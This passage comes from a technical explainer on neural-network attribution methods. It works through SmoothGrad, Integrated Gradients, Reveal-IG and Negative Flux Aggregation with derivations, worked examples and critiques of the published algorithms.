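$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

Moving $x$ slightly moves every copy by the same amount, so the change in the average output is the average of the changes:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

With enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the ordinary gradient of the blurred model. This equality holds for ReLU networks because they have no jumps, their slopes are bounded, and the borders between their linear pieces, where the gradient is undefined, have zero volume, so random copies almost never land on them. Jumps matter because a step function has slope 0 everywhere except at its jump, so its average sampled gradient is 0 even though its blurred version rises. *Subdifferentially polynomially bounded functions and Gaussian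 smoothing-based zeroth-order optimization* (2024) proves the equality for a broad class of functions with kinks.

The identity applies only to signed gradients. For $f(x) = |x|$ at $x = 0$, half the copies have slope 1 and half have slope −1. The signed average is 0, which is the correct slope because the blurred function has its minimum there. Averaging absolute values gives 1 instead.

Blurring reduces both problems of the plain gradient. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the average slopes at 0.999 and 1.001 are 0.501 and 0.499, whereas the plain gradients are 1 and 0. At $x = 2$, only noisy copies of the input that fall below 1 have a non-zero slope. The average slope there is 0.02 with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.16 with $\sigma = 1$, so it reflects the earlier rise only if the noise is large enough to reach it.

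### Whether SmoothGrad smooths

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient at all. They expand it as a Taylor series, which begins

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \partial_i f(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_j^2}\,\partial_i f(x) + \dots$$

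The series consists of the plain gradient and higher derivatives, and they find no separate smoothing term in it. But the higher derivatives together produce the smoothing. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(100x)$$

whose output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, although its slope, $1 + \cos(100x)$, swings between 0 and 2. Averaging with noise $\sigma$ multiplies the cosine by $e^{-5000\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 0.03$ this factor is 0.011, so the average slope stays between 0.989 and 1.011. The Taylor series of that exponential is the series of higher derivatives.

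The expansion also assumes a smooth function. In a ReLU network, all higher derivatives are zero inside a linear piece, so the series contains only the plain gradient. The true average, however, includes the slopes of neighbouring pieces. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth and rely on results showing that networks can approximate smooth functions.

Low-pass filtering removes fast fluctuations and keeps slow ones. *DAVE* (2026) applies the same kind of averaging to vision transformers, a type of image network, but replaces the raw gradient with a matrix derived from the network's effective linear transformation of the image.

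### From a ball to its surface

The average gradient has a simple geometric form if we average over a ball instead of using Gaussian noise. Let $B$ be the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. If we slide $B$ a tiny distance $h$ in the direction of feature $i$, we can calculate the change in the integral of $f$ over the ball in two ways.

First, every point in the ball moves by $h$, so $f$ changes there by $h\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The total change is $h$ times the integral of that slope over the ball. Second, the ball gains a thin layer at the front and loses one at the back, while everything in between stays inside it. If $n$ is the outward normal, the unit vector that points straight out of the surface, the layer has thickness $h\,n_i$, which is negative at the back. The total change is therefore $h$ times the integral of $f\,n_i$ over the surface. Setting the two equal gives

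$$\int_B \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, dV = \oint_{\partial B} f\, n_i\, dS$$

The ball's surface area is $d/r$ times its volume, so dividing both sides by the volume turns the integrals into averages:

$$\underset{B}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\nabla f = \frac{d}{r}\;\underset{\partial B}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\big[f(x + rn)\, n\big] = \frac{d}{2r}\;\underset{\partial B}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\big[\big(f(x+rn) - f(x-rn)\big)\, n\big]$$

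The last step pairs opposite points. *Constrained Global Optimization by Smoothing* (2023) gives the formula in this form, which requires only the function's outputs. In one dimension, the surface is two points, and the average slope is $(f(x+r) - f(x-r))/(2r)$.

The identity shows that the average gradient over a ball can miss large features inside it, even though the average includes every point in the ball. Adding a bump to the output entirely inside the ball does not change the values on the surface, so it does not change the average gradient either. The slopes on opposite sides of the bump cancel.

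Gaussian noise has no sharp edge, and the corresponding identity is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_i\, f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

Here a bump to one side of the input does affect the attributions. It raises the attribution of feature $i$ if it lies where $x_i$ is larger than at the input, and lowers it if $x_i$ is smaller there. A symmetric bump centred on the input still contributes nothing.

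For an image with 150,528 dimensions, a uniform average over the ball measures slopes at almost exactly the distance $r$ from the input, because half of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.0005% of its radius. Gaussian noise also puts almost all copies at about the same distance from the input. With $\sigma$ at 15% of the pixel range, that distance is 15% of the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

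### A tie between two features

The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how averaging gradients over a region can help where integrating them along a line fails. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) is undefined at (1, 1), because $x_1 = x_2$ at every point on the line between them, and $f$ has no gradient at such points.

A disc around (1, 1) has no such difficulty. The diagonal cuts it into two equal halves, with gradient (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other, and the average is (½, ½). The surface identity gives the same result. At angle $\theta$ the normal is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and the output is $1 + r\max(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so the first component is

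$$\frac{2}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\big(1 + r\max(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)\big)\cos\theta\; d\theta = \frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2} = \frac12$$

The average also changes gradually as the input moves away from the tie:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | Average over a disc of radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Undefined | Undefined | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (1, 0.999) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
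| (1, 0.95) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.72, 0.28) |
| (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

At (1, 0.95), raising $x_2$ by more than 0.05 would raise the output. The disc average reflects this, but the line from (0, 0) does not, because it never enters the region where $x_2 > x_1$.

Lin, Zheng and Jordan (2022), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, relate the ball average to the Goldstein subdifferential, which is the set of gradients within distance $r$ of the input, together with all their weighted averages. At (1, 1) it contains every pair $(t, 1-t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The ball average always belongs to this set, and it weights each gradient by the volume of the region where it occurs.

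It is also possible to repair Integrated Gradients by smoothing the network instead of the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it:

$$s_\alpha(z) = \frac{\ln(1 + e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the rounded network approaches the original, and they prove that its Integrated Gradients attributions approach the original's too, provided that almost none of the line runs along a border. This condition fails at the tie, but the rounded network still has attributions there. If we write the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, those attributions are (½, ½) for every $\alpha$.

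However, this repair depends on how the network computes the function. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)) + x_2$ also computes the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replacing both ReLUs with softplus gives attributions of (⅓, ⅔) at the tie for every $\alpha$, which violates implementation invariance. The disc average depends only on the function, so it gives (½, ½) for both networks.

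### Fitting a linear model to the neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as *local function approximation*. The explanation is a linear model $g(x) = w \cdot x$ that approximates the network $f$ on perturbed versions of the input, and its weights $w$ are the attributions. Each method needs a distribution of perturbations and a loss that measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$.

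For gradient methods they use a *gradient-matching* loss, which compares slopes instead of outputs. If $\xi$ is the noise and $x_\xi$ the perturbed input, the loss is

$$\ell = \big\|\nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi g(\xi)\big\|^2$$

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise with one independent entry per feature. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, multiplies the whole input by a single random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The expected losses become

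$$L_{\text{SmoothGrad}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\big\|\nabla f(x + \xi) - w\big\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{IG}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\,\big\|x \odot \nabla f(\alpha x) - w\big\|^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors feature by feature. The vector with the smallest expected squared distance from a random vector is its mean. The best $w$ is therefore the average gradient in the first case, which is SmoothGrad, and $x$ times the average gradient along the line in the second, which is Integrated Gradients. The noise has $d$ degrees of freedom for SmoothGrad and one for Integrated Gradients.

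In their proof of the second result, Han and colleagues write the noise for Integrated Gradients as a vector with one entry per feature. These entries must all take the same value. If they varied independently, the samples would fill the box between zero and the input. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1), the weights would then be ½ and ⅓, which do not add up to the output of 1, whereas Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓. But if the noise is a single number from the start, the loss compares only the slope of the output along the line with the sum of the weights. This fixes the sum at $f(x) - f(0)$ but does not determine how it is split between the features. To get the Integrated Gradients split, we have to take the slope with respect to each entry separately and only then set the entries equal.

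### Recovering a linear model

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing between methods. If the network is a linear model, $f(x) = w_f \cdot x$, the explanation should recover that model. SmoothGrad returns $w_f$, while Integrated Gradients returns $w_f \odot x$. For the two investments in Ancona and colleagues' example, SmoothGrad gives the returns per dollar (1.05 and 10), and Integrated Gradients gives the contributions (105,000 and 10,000 dollars).

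They checked this with a linear regression that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features, using World Health Organization data. At 100 test points, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights, while Integrated Gradients returned each weight times its input. This result follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software is correct.

Han and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad or the plain gradient for continuous data on these grounds. The recommendation makes sense for the local question, but $w_f \odot x$ is the right answer to the baseline question. The test also gives no reason to prefer averaging over a region to averaging along a line, because any weighted average of gradients passes if the weights sum to 1, wherever the gradients are taken. Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss, replacing $g(\xi)$ with $g(x_\xi)$, removes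 the factor $x$ from Integrated Gradients and leaves the average gradient along the line, which also recovers a linear model. If $x_i = 0$, however, the changed loss puts no condition on $w_i$, so a black pixel's weight is undetermined.

To see what a region adds, we need a nonlinear model. Consider again

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 10\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) because the squared term has no slope along the diagonal. SmoothGrad gives (½, ½) as well, because the slopes of the squared term on either side of the diagonal cancel. The losses differ greatly, however. On the line, the linear model fits perfectly and the loss is 0. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ the loss is 16, although the squared length of $w$ is only 0.5. The neighbourhood does contain the evidence that the model changes quickly off the diagonal, but it appears in the spread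 of the gradients and not in their average.

The smallest possible SmoothGrad loss is the variance of the gradient, summed over the features. VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, gives this variance for each feature separately, which here is 8 for both. Seo and colleagues show that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient at the input. It is zero for any linear model, however steep, so it can supplement the average gradient but not replace it.

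Han and colleagues also describe C-LIME, which fits the linear model to outputs instead of slopes. With Gaussian noise, it converges to the same weights as SmoothGrad, by the Gaussian identity above. It can also explain a model whose gradients are unavailable. They give no general rule for choosing the neighbourhood, and they prove a no-free-lunch theorem that no single explanation is faithful in all neighbourhoods.

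### The costs of a neighbourhood

SmoothGrad does not satisfy completeness. Its attributions are rates, such as dollars of return per dollar invested, and their sum does not correspond to any difference in output. The surface identity gives each feature's average slope in terms of the outputs around the input, but it does not divide the prediction among the features.

The user also has to choose a radius. Lin and colleagues give bounds that show the trade-off. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$, then averaging over a ball of radius $r$ changes the output by at most $rL$, while the gradient of the blurred model changes by at most

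$$\frac{c\,L\sqrt{d}}{r}$$

per unit of distance, where $c$ is a constant. Doubling the radius halves the second bound and doubles the first, so the attributions become more stable but describe a function that may be further from the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* accordingly classes SmoothGrad among the methods that explain a smooth surrogate of the model. This is a drawback if the user wants the exact slope at $x$. If the question is how the output responds to changes of a stated size, the surrogate is a reasonable thing to explain, provided that the size comes from the question and not from which heatmap looks best.

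A third problem is that noisy images may not resemble real data. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 50 noisy copies of each and noise at 20% of the pixel range. Every image had copies with impossible pixel values, darker than black or brighter than white, and such values made up 12.6% of all pixel values. Adding more copies does not help, because they come from the same distribution. In one of the paper's examples, the map stabilised at around 50 to 70 copies but still had speckles at the object's edges.

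AdaptGrad keeps more of the noisy pixel values within the valid range by giving each pixel its own noise level, proportional to its distance from the nearer end of the range. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, this cuts the expected share of out-of-range values from 16% to 1.4%. But a completely black or white pixel gets no noise. It can still receive an attribution, because its gradient is averaged over changes in the other pixels, but the neighbourhood no longer includes changes to that pixel. Noisy copies that stay within the range are still unrealistic, because most photographs don't have random speckles.

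### A path of shrinking distributions

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) introduced Reveal-IG, which combines a neighbourhood with a path. It moves a probability distribution that starts broad and shrinks around the input, whereas Integrated Gradients moves a single point from the baseline to the input.

For images, each colour value $z_i$ is an independent Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The quantity to explain is the average output over the distribution:

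$$G(\mu, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(z)\big], \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

Murphy and Shrestha rescale pixel values so that 0 is roughly the average over the training data and 1 is a typical deviation from it. The path starts at $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$. It ends at $\mu_i = x_i$ with a small remaining noise level, usually 0.25, which is about 5% of the pixel range. With $\ell_i = \log \sigma_i^2$, the attribution is the sum of two integrals along the path:

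$$a_i = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\, d\mu_i \;+\; \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \ell_i}\, d\ell_i$$

The first term credits a feature for the movement of its mean. Its slope, $\partial G/\partial \mu_i$, is the average gradient over the current distribution, which is a SmoothGrad value at every step of the path. The second term credits a feature for becoming less uncertain. For a smooth function, $\partial G/\partial \ell_i$ equals $\tfrac12\sigma_i^2$ times the average second derivative with respect to feature $i$, so this term depends on the output's curvature.

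The second term can give a feature credit even when the feature equals its reference value. For $f(x) = 1 - x^2$ at $x = 0$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 0 because the input equals the baseline. In Reveal-IG the mean also stays at 0, but the average output rises from 0 at $\sigma = 1$ to 0.94 at $\sigma = 0.25$, so the attribution is 0.94.

For tabular data, the method draws each feature's values from the training set and gradually favours those close to the actual value. This version uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees.

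### The shadow of a distant bump

Murphy and Shrestha tested how much the attributions depend on what the model does far from the input. They used functions of two features and moved a localised bump around a circle centred on the origin while recording the attributions at the fixed point (1, 1). Although the bump stayed far from (1, 1), the Integrated Gradients attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. They call this effect a shadow, because structure near the origin affects the attributions of every point behind it.

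For a Gaussian bump of height $H$ and width $s$, far from both ends of the line, we can calculate the size of the shadow. If the line passes the bump's centre at a distance $q$, the credit that shifts from one feature to the other is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{2}\; H\;\frac{q}{s}\; e^{-q^2/2s^2}$$

This is zero when the line goes exactly through the centre and reaches its maximum of $0.76H$ at $q = s$. The maximum does not depend on the bump's width, because a narrower bump affects a shorter part of the line but has proportionally steeper sides. Even a very narrow bump can therefore shift attribution equal to about three quarters of its height between the features, without changing the output at either end of the line.

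Reveal-IG showed a weaker version of the same shadow, because averaging over a broad distribution flattens a distant bump before the distribution concentrates around the input. In two dimensions, noise of standard deviation 0.5 reduces a bump of width 0.1 to 4% of its height. The shadow does not vanish, because the path still passes near the bump.

Across 100 ImageNet images, Integrated Gradients accumulated most of its attribution early on the path, while the interpolated image was still close to the baseline, whereas Reveal-IG accumulated most of it late, when the distribution had begun to concentrate around the input image. Murphy and Shrestha's image benchmarks are broadly favourable to Reveal-IG, but it is slower. With ten samples at each of 50 steps, it takes 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.165 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

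### What remains of completeness

The chain rule applies to $G$ just as it does to $f$, so the attributions sum to the change in the average output:

$$\sum_i a_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{end}}\big[f(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[f(z)\big]$$

This is completeness for the blurred model. The path ends at a small cloud around the input, so the sum involves the average output over that cloud rather than $f(x)$. In the example of $1 - x^2$, the attribution is 0.94, while the actual output is 1. Shrinking the final noise to zero would remove this difference, but Murphy and Shrestha found that the maps lose focus when the final noise is below about ⅛.

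They also tried setting the final noise for each image to the largest level that keeps the average class score above 95% of its original value. This limits the gap, but it makes the path depend on the model, so linearity over models fails. With a fixed noise level, linearity over models and dummy both hold.

Reveal-IG still uses unrealistic samples, because it varies pixels independently and starts the path with images of pure noise. It also does not answer the local question. For a linear model, the second derivatives are zero and each mean moves from 0 to $x_i$, so the attribution is $w_i x_i$, the same as for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

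## Negative Flux Aggregation and the case for measuring flow through a surface

SmoothGrad averages the gradients around an input whether they point towards the input or away from it. Negative Flux Aggregation, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this direction. An objection to path methods led them to it, but flux measures something different from both a path attribution and an average slope.

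### From paths to flux

Li and colleagues start by asking how the network behaves near the input and where its decision boundary lies. They argue that averaging gradients over a neighbourhood does not account for how the output $f(x)$ results from gradients accumulating on the way to $x$.

Path methods accumulate gradients in only one dimension, and nobody can compute every possible baseline and path. Li and colleagues therefore surround the input with a closed surface and measure how much of the gradient field passes through it. Pan (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications*, gives an earlier account of the method, which aims to remove the dependence on a chosen baseline and path.

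### The divergence theorem

The gradient attaches an arrow to every possible input, pointing in the direction in which the output rises fastest. We can picture the arrows as the velocity of a fluid, although nothing actually flows. If $n$ is the outward normal of a closed surface $\partial B$ around a region $B$, the flux is

$$\oint_{\partial B} \nabla f \cdot n\; dS$$

A point on the surface contributes positively if the output rises on the way out through it, and negatively if the output falls.

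The divergence at a point is the flux through a tiny surface around that point, divided by the volume inside. To calculate it, take a tiny box with its faces perpendicular to the feature axes. On the two faces perpendicular to axis $i$, the outward normals are opposite, so the flux through the pair is the difference between the slopes $\partial f/\partial x_i$ on the two faces, times the area of a face. That difference is the second derivative times the width of the box. The pair therefore contributes $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$ times the volume, and adding up all the pairs gives

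$$\operatorname{div} \nabla f = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

A larger region consists of many such boxes. Whatever flows out of one box through a shared face flows into its neighbour, so these contributions cancel and only the outer surface remains. This is the divergence theorem:

$$\oint_{\partial B} \nabla f \cdot n\; dS = \int_B \operatorname{div} \nabla f\; dV$$

For example, let $f = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$, and let $B$ be the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The second derivatives are 1 and 4, so the divergence is 5 everywhere and its integral over the disc is $5\pi$. On the circle, the outward component of the gradient is $\cos^2\theta + 4\sin^2\theta$, which also integrates to $5\pi$.

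The theorem also holds for each feature separately, because we can apply it to a field that keeps only component $i$ of the gradient:

$$\oint_{\partial B} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, n_i\; dS = \int_B \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\; dV$$

In the example, the shares of the two features are $\pi$ and $4\pi$. Li and colleagues similarly obtain one number per feature by replacing the dot product with an element-wise product. The theorem also avoids second derivatives, which take much more computation than gradients, because the left-hand side requires only gradients on the surface.

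### What the total flux measures

Feature $i$'s share of the total flux is the model's second derivative with respect to that feature, integrated over the ball, so it measures curvature rather than slope. In a linear model every second derivative is zero, so as much of the field enters the ball as leaves it, and every feature gets zero however steep the model is.

The flux at a point on a sphere around $x$ is also the rate at which the output changes as we move directly away from $x$. Its average over the sphere is therefore the rate at which the average output on the sphere changes as the radius grows. Around a peak, the output falls in every direction, so the total flux is negative. On an even slope, the rise on one side balances the fall on the other, so the total flux is zero.

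Flux can detect structure that other methods miss. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both give ½ to each feature of

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 10\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

at (1, 1), and neither result reflects the steep squared term. Both second derivatives equal 20, so each feature's flux through a circle of radius $r$ is $20\pi r^2$. This picks up the squared term but contains no trace of the slope of ½.

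Flux can also miss structure that path methods detect. For $f = x_1x_2$, the second derivative with respect to each feature is zero, so both features get zero flux at every input and every radius. How a path method splits the attribution between features depends on the mixed second derivative, which the flux shares do not include.

### Every baseline on a sphere

Li and colleagues present flux as the extension of path accumulation to all directions. For straight paths, this idea can be made exact. Place a baseline at $x' = x + Rn$, at distance $R$ from the input in the direction $n$. The straight line to the input passes through the points $x + rn$ as $r$ falls from $R$ to 0, so Integrated Gradients gives

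$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x;\, x + Rn) = -\int_0^R n_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + rn)\; dr$$

The integrand is feature $i$'s flux at one point of the sphere of radius $r$. Now average over all directions $n$. The average flux on a sphere is the total flux divided by the surface area. By the divergence theorem, it equals the average second derivative inside times the ratio of volume to area, which is $r/d$. So

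$$\underset{n}{\mathrm{avg}}\;\mathrm{IG}_i(x;\, x+Rn) = -\int_0^R \underset{n}{\mathrm{avg}}\left[n_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+rn)\right] dr = -\int_0^R \frac{r}{d}\;\underset{B_r}{\mathrm{avg}}\left[\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right] dr$$

where $B_r$ is the ball of radius $r$. Integrated Gradients, averaged over all baselines on a sphere, is therefore minus the mean flux of each feature, integrated over the radius. The minus sign appears because the paths run inwards while the normal points outwards.

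For $f = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$ at (0, 0) with $R = 1$, the formula gives attributions of −¼ for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Their sum, −1.25, equals the output at the centre (0) minus the average output on the circle (1.25), so the attributions satisfy completeness for baselines distributed uniformly on the circle.

Weighting all directions equally thus removes the slope and leaves the curvature. In a linear model, the attributions cancel for any set of baselines whose average is the input, not only a sphere. Curved paths would not help, because the attributions would still sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baselines, which is zero here.

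Recovering the slope from flux requires treating some directions differently from others. One way is to use a single baseline, which distinguishes one direction from the rest. Li and colleagues instead separate the flux into its positive and negative parts.

### Keeping only the negative flux

Their reason for separating the two parts is about classification. Suppose that the network assigns $x$ to class A. Where the flux is negative, leaving the neighbourhood lowers the score of class A, for example from 0.99 to 0.8. Where it is positive, leaving raises the score. Li and colleagues consider the second case less informative because the network already predicts A, and they are more interested in the direction of the decision boundary than in the opposite direction. They therefore integrate only over $S^-$, the part of the sphere where $\nabla f \cdot n$ is negative:

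$$a_i = \int_{S^-} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, n_i\; dS$$

A small sphere shows which way the score falls near the input, but that may not be the direction of the nearest boundary. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes *Boundary-based Integrated Gradients*, which accounts for the boundary more directly by using the closest adversarial example as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, on the grounds that the gradient at the input can differ from the direction perpendicular to the nearby boundary.

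The formula measures different things in different neighbourhoods. On a nearly even slope, about half the sphere has negative flux, and the result depends on the slope. At a peak, all the flux is negative, so the formula gives the total flux, which depends only on curvature. For $f = -\tfrac12 x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$ at (0, 0), the attributions on the unit circle are $-\pi$ and $-4\pi$, although the gradient at the centre is zero. A saturated prediction can therefore still get non-zero attributions, which is an advantage over the plain gradient, but their size can reflect either slope or curvature.

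### The test of a linear model

Li and colleagues justify the formula with a linear model. They state that summing the vectors with negative flux over a sphere gives a result equivalent to the model's weight vector, and they assume that the same sum therefore gives a local linear approximation of a network. We can check this with

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$$

and a circle of radius 1 around any input. The gradient is (3, −4) everywhere and has length 5. Negative flux occurs on the half of the circle that faces against the gradient. The outward normals on a half circle add up to a vector of length 2 through its middle, which here is

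$$\int_{S^-} n\; dS = -2\left(\tfrac35,\, -\tfrac45\right) = (-1.2,\; 1.6)$$

Multiplying each entry by the corresponding slope gives $3 \times (-1.2) = -3.6$ and $-4 \times 1.6 = -6.4$. The weights have opposite signs, but both attributions are negative, and their ratio is 9 to 16 instead of 3 to 4. In general, the formula gives

$$a_i = -\kappa\,\frac{w_i^2}{|w|}$$

for a linear model, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that depends on the radius and the number of features. Squaring the weights removes their signs.

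The verbal claim is correct, however, if the vectors in question are the gradients themselves. It is also correct if they are the normal components of the gradients, treated as vectors that point along the normal. The problem comes from the element-wise product:

| What we add up over the negative half of the circle | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $\nabla f$ | 9.42 | −12.57 |
| Normal component as a vector, $(\nabla f \cdot n)\,n$ | 4.71 | −6.28 |
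| Element-wise product, $\nabla f \odot n$ | −3.6 | −6.4 |

Li and colleagues chose the element-wise product because the attributions of a linear model are often written as weight times input, $w_i x_i$. Their formula replaces the input with the normal. But over the negative half of the sphere, the normals tend to point in the direction opposite to the weights, so each weight affects the attribution twice, once directly and once through the normals.

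Using $(\nabla f \cdot n)\,n$ instead would recover the weights up to a positive factor. It would also remove the need to separate by sign, because both halves of the sphere give the same result for a linear model. Averaging the full-sphere version over all radii up to $R$ and multiplying by $d$ gives exactly the average gradient over the ball, which is the kind of quantity SmoothGrad estimates.

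The squared weights measure how much each feature contributes to the steepest fall in the output. If we move against the gradient, which lowers the output fastest, each feature moves in proportion to its slope and lowers the output in proportion to its slope again, so its share of the fall is proportional to the square. Important Direction Gradient Integration, another method that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* covers, divides the change in output at each step of a path in the same proportions. These shares don't show whether a feature has to increase or decrease to lower the output, which anyone asking about local behaviour would want to know.

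The formula is also not linear over models. It gives the first feature −6 for the model $3x_1$ and the second feature −8 for the model $-4x_2$. For the sum of the two models, it gives −3.6 and −6.4, although the features do not interact. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that choosing an attribution method that is linear and meets one further condition amounts to choosing a family of measures over the input space. These measures may depend on the input and the feature but not on the model. The negative half of a sphere does not fit this description, because the model's gradient determines which half is negative.

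### The algorithm

The formula requires points on the sphere with negative flux. Li and colleagues reject drawing random points and keeping the suitable ones, because there is no guarantee that a given number of points is enough, or that any have negative flux.

Their first concern is justified for images. In a linear model, half of all random points qualify, so they are easy to find, but each carries little information. The entries of a random normal in $d$ dimensions are about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and the average normal over the negative half has a length of only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, spread over all the features. If the weights are similar in size, a typical feature's attribution is as large as its sampling error only after about $\pi d/2$ points, or about 236,000 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

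The published algorithm searches for suitable points instead. In the main comparison, its radius $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and it collects 1, 10 or 20 points. The steps are:

1. Set all attributions to zero.
2. Draw a random point $\tilde x$ on the sphere of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$.
3. Compute the gradient at $\tilde x$, and replace $\tilde x$ with $x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(\tilde x))$.
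4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a maximum of $m = 20$ times.
5. Compute the gradient at the final $\tilde x$, and add $\nabla f(\tilde x) \odot (x - \tilde x)$ to the attributions.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the desired number of points has contributed.

Step 2 is inside the inner loop, so each pass draws a new starting point and discards the previous pass's result. Twenty passes therefore give the same distribution of results as one. Pan prints the loop in the same form. To improve a point gradually, the search would have to draw the starting point once, before the inner loop.

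The experiments probably did not follow the printed loop exactly. Li and colleagues report that the search took an average of only 1.7 steps per image on VGG19 and ResNet152 and 1.9 on InceptionV3, but the printed loop has no condition for stopping before step 20. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the method finds its points by gradient descent from $x$, much like Adversarial Gradient Integration, which stops when the predicted class changes. A similar stopping rule would explain the short searches. Li and colleagues have released an implementation, where anyone reproducing their scores can check for such a rule.

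### What the signed step does

Taking the sign of the gradient in step 3 is deterministic, but Li and colleagues did it to add randomness. They expected that the search would otherwise favour the points with the most negative flux instead of spreading evenly over all points with negative flux. The only randomness comes from the starting point, and in a linear model every starting point leads to the same place.

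The signed step also leaves the sphere. It moves every feature by $\varepsilon$, so $\tilde x$ lands $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the input, which is $388\varepsilon$ for a 224 × 224 colour image. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the starting point is 0.1 from the input and typically differs from it by about 0.0003 in each colour value. The final point is 38.8 away and differs by 0.1 in every colour value. The algorithm therefore chooses its direction very close to the input but takes the gradient used in the attribution from much further away. This weakens the argument Li and colleagues use to connect negative flux with a lower output, which relies on the radius being small enough to approximate the flux by $(f(\tilde x) - f(x))/\varepsilon$.

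For $f = 3x_1 - 4x_2$, the signed step leads from any starting point to $\tilde x = x - \varepsilon(1, -1)$. Each point then contributes

$$(3, -4) \odot \varepsilon(1, -1) = \varepsilon\,(3, 4)$$

This is $\varepsilon$ times the absolute gradient. Its components have the correct ratio of 3 to 4, unlike the formula's, but the signs are still missing. Without the sign operation, the contribution would be $\varepsilon(1.8, 3.2)$, which is proportional to the formula's result apart from an overall minus sign. The sign operation, which is meant to make the approximation more even, therefore changes what the algorithm approximates.

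In a nonlinear model, a feature's contribution is negative only if its slope has opposite signs at the starting point and at $\tilde x$. A negative attribution therefore indicates that the slope changes sign nearby, not that the feature counts against the prediction. With only two classes, Adversarial Gradient Integration also adds up absolute gradients and has a similar problem.

### The baselines that remain

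Li and colleagues describe the method as free of baselines and paths, with a single radius to control the smoothing. Pan notes that with one point, it reduces to Integrated Gradients with a random baseline, except that it evaluates the gradient at a single point instead of integrating along a path. The similarity comes from the algorithm's final term, which multiplies the gradient at $\tilde x$ by $x_i - \tilde x_i$, the same distance that Integrated Gradients uses with baseline $\tilde x$.

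The same term comes from a first-order Taylor expansion around $\tilde x$, as Li and colleagues point out:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \nabla f(\tilde x) \cdot (x - \tilde x) + \eta$$

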